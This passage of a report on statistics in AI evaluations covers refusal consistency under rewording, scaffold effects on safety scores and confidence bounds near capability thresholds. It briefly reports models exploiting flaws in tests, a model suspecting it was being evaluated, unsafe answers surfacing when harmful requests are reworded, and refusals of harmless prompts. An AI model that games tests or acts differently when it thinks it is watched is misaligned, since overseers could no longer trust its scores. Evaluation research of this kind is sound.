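| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 25.1% |

Between 5% and 13% of requests received a safe response in the standard form and an unsafe one in at least one other form. Zhou and colleagues conclude that testing only the standard form underestimates unsafe compliance. That holds for the last column, which can only rise as evaluators add forms. But for three of the five models, the standard form gave a higher rate of unsafe responses than the average across the five forms. Part of that difference may exist because some rewordings softened the request. The judge rated 82–94% of them as keeping the harmful intent, depending on the form.

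When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with 250 harmless requests, 6–18% received an answer in the standard form but a refusal in at least one other. Rewording therefore seems to make the models' decisions less predictable in general, not just weaken their safeguards.

Zhou and colleagues also repeated the standard form five times with two of the models, and no safety label changed, whereas Larsen found changes in 5–12% of requests at the same temperature. Several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy. Zhou and colleagues used a two-way label and ran their judge at temperature 0, while Larsen used a three-way label and left the judge at its default temperature of 1. The 370 requests also covered four kinds of harm, none of them copyright.

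Two models can refuse harmless prompts equally often but differ in how consistently they treat similar prompts. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested nine models on about 10,000 harmless prompts grouped into close paraphrases. Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. By the study's measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals clashed severely with its answers to similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

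That contrast probably exaggerates the difference. The measure scores how differently a model processes a refused prompt and similar prompts that it answered, and a clash counts as severe from a score of 0.75. The average score was 0.74 for Mistral, just below the cutoff, and 0.67 for Qwen, well below it, so a slightly different cutoff could change the ratio greatly.

### Safety scores with different scaffolds

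Many safety benchmarks send questions straight to the model, although people often use the model inside a scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses in total. Gringras published the plan for this main experiment in advance.

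Two scaffolds, ReAct and a multi-agent design, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. This was within the two-point margin Gringras set for treating a scaffold as equivalent to direct questioning. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to several copies of the model and combines the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1.

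Map-reduce also changed the test, because it usually left out the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question. The copies of the model therefore answered an open question, and a final step used their answers to choose an option. In a separate comparison, removing the options from identical items raised the bias score by 4.8 points and the sycophancy score by 19.6 points, where higher scores mean safer behaviour. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a judge marked the open ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring and are not evidence that the models became safer.

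The averages don't show the large differences between models. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 on the same items. A developer therefore can't assume the average effect of a scaffold applies to its own model.

Scaffolds accounted for 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. As with the small shares on coding benchmarks, this doesn't rule out shifts large enough to matter. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the data can't show whether such a score would be useful. He built much of the test software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models, and calls for an independent team to repeat the work using a different model.

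### No failures in 300 attempts

A refusal test may find no failures at all. The ordinary formula then gives a standard error of zero, which would imply perfect certainty. An evaluator can instead calculate how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. If each of n independent attempts has a probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

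upper 95% limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

| Attempts without a failure | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

A model can complete 300 test attempts without a failure and still have a failure rate that matters at scale. If it fails on average once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 74% chance of showing no failures in the test. Over a million similar requests, it would fail about 1,000 times.

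The limit also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten requests repeated 30 times each, and the model either always fails on a request or never does. The repetitions then add no information, so the test amounts to ten trials, and the upper limit on the share of similar requests that would produce a failure is 26%.

An evaluator can only count the failures that the scoring method detects. If a judge recognises half of the unsafe responses, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 attempts with no detected failures doubles to about 2%. Zhou and colleagues also tried a program that searches for set phrases. It marked fewer than 1% of responses as unsafe, while their judge's average rates were between 8% and 13%.

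Finally, the limit applies only to the kind of prompt, sampling and scaffold used in the test. When Zhou and colleagues repeated 370 requests with the same wording at temperature 0, no new unsafe responses appeared, which gave a 95% interval from 0 to 1.0%. When they reworded the requests, new unsafe responses appeared for 9.2% of requests with GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% with DeepSeek-V3. The interval was correct for repetitions of one wording, but it didn't cover changes in wording. Similarly, 300 attempts without a failure in a chat window put no limit on the failure rate of an agent that has tools and works for hours.

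### Scores near a capability threshold

Some developers promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Suppose a policy sets that level at 50% on a test of 200 hacking tasks, and a model scores 42% with one scaffold. The standard error is 3.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from 35.2% to 48.8%, entirely below the threshold.

If the scaffold's effect on this model has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the same as the interaction on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the total standard error is 4.9 points. The interval then runs from 32.3% to 51.7%, which includes the threshold. Using 2,000 tasks with the original scaffold would narrow the ordinary interval to between 39.8% and 44.2%, making the model look more safely below the threshold even though no other scaffold had been tested.

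The wider interval describes an average over scaffolds, but a capable attacker would look for a good one, so the interval is still not quite what the decision requires. If a better scaffold raises the score by 10 points, from 42% to 52%, the model is over the threshold, however precisely the evaluator measured the 42%. Gaps of that size have occurred on coding and web-research benchmarks. A low score after elicitation is only a lower bound on ability, so to claim that the model is below the threshold, an evaluator needs evidence that a serious search for better set-ups failed to raise the score that high.

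Scoring choices can matter just as much. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours when it counted successes that exploited flaws in the tests, and about 6 hours when it didn't. With a threshold of 8 hours, the two estimates would have led to opposite decisions.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI describes an experiment in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reasons to think that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but Apollo found signs that the model suspected an evaluation in 52% of samples, and in none from the comparison condition. More runs of the same test would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

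### Intervals in system cards and benchmarks

As Messing reports, OpenAI calculated the error bars in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, and the card warns that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". The problems stay the same in every resample, so the intervals don't account for uncertainty from the choice of problems.

On a small test, the standard error can be much larger when it includes the choice of problems. The earlier hypothetical model has a 90% chance of solving each problem in one half of the test and a 30% chance for each problem in the other half. If it attempts each of 50 problems ten times, the standard error from random variation between attempts is 1.7 percentage points. Including the choice of problems raises it to 4.6 points. Neither figure includes variation from changing the scaffold or the prompt.

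Other organisations' evaluations have similar gaps. In Messing's survey of ten benchmarks, SWE-bench and τ-bench gave no interval, while MLE-bench and PaperBench gave standard errors across repeated runs. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena gave intervals that accounted for the sampling of items. None of the ten measured how much of the variance came from prompts or temperature. The survey describes particular editions, and newer system cards and benchmarks may use other methods.

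### Disclosing a setting and measuring its effect

A developer discloses a setting by stating, for example, that its agent used a certain scaffold and a budget of 10 million tokens. This lets others repeat the test and judge whether the set-up was sensible. To measure the effect of a setting, the developer has to run the same model with at least one alternative. The UK test of hacking skills did this for budgets by comparing 10 million with 100 million tokens. A report that covered only the smaller budget would have fully disclosed its settings but not shown that performance was still rising.

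OpenAI's 2026 guide for outside evaluators focuses mainly on disclosure. It says reports should state the claim, the tasks, the model and its reasoning setting, the tools, the scaffold, the safeguards and the budget. They should also explain how evaluators looked for cheating, refusals and leaked answers, and how any cases affected the result. These details would make many reports easier to interpret. The closing list of requirements doesn't mention confidence intervals or tests with a second scaffold, although the guide says the scaffold can determine whether an ability appears. The guide leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour.

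The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends running several trials per item, documenting the reason for the sampling settings, and reporting standard errors or intervals with every result. It also advises evaluators to check automated judges against human ratings and to consider worst-case statistics when they assess risk. The guide doesn't cover tests of refusals or of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves evaluations of agents to other documents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to agent evaluations too.

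The guide suggests using 70–80% of the items to tune the set-up and keeping 20–30% for the final test, which could widen the error bars considerably. On GPQA-Diamond, this would leave about 50 of the 198 questions for the final test. At a score of 60%, the standard error would be 6.9 points, compared with 3.5 if all 198 were used. The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more, so an evaluator with a short test should probably tune on fewer items.

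According to the same guide, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results carry over to real-world conditions. A developer could show reproducibility by running one scaffold repeatedly, but those runs would provide little evidence of external validity if people use the model with other scaffolds.

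The US agency NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations of models and agents in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results. NIST took comments until the end of March and intends the practices to be voluntary. Its separate report on statistical models gives methods for calculating intervals.

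Evaluators can measure some effects without repeating the whole test. Suppose an evaluator runs 500 tasks with one scaffold, then reruns a random 100 of them with another, adding 20% to the number of attempts. If the scaffolds give different results on 20 of the 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √20/100, or 4.5 points. The rerun would usually detect a gap of 15 points but not one of 5. If a score is 8 points below a threshold, even this rough check would be more informative than another run with the first scaffold.
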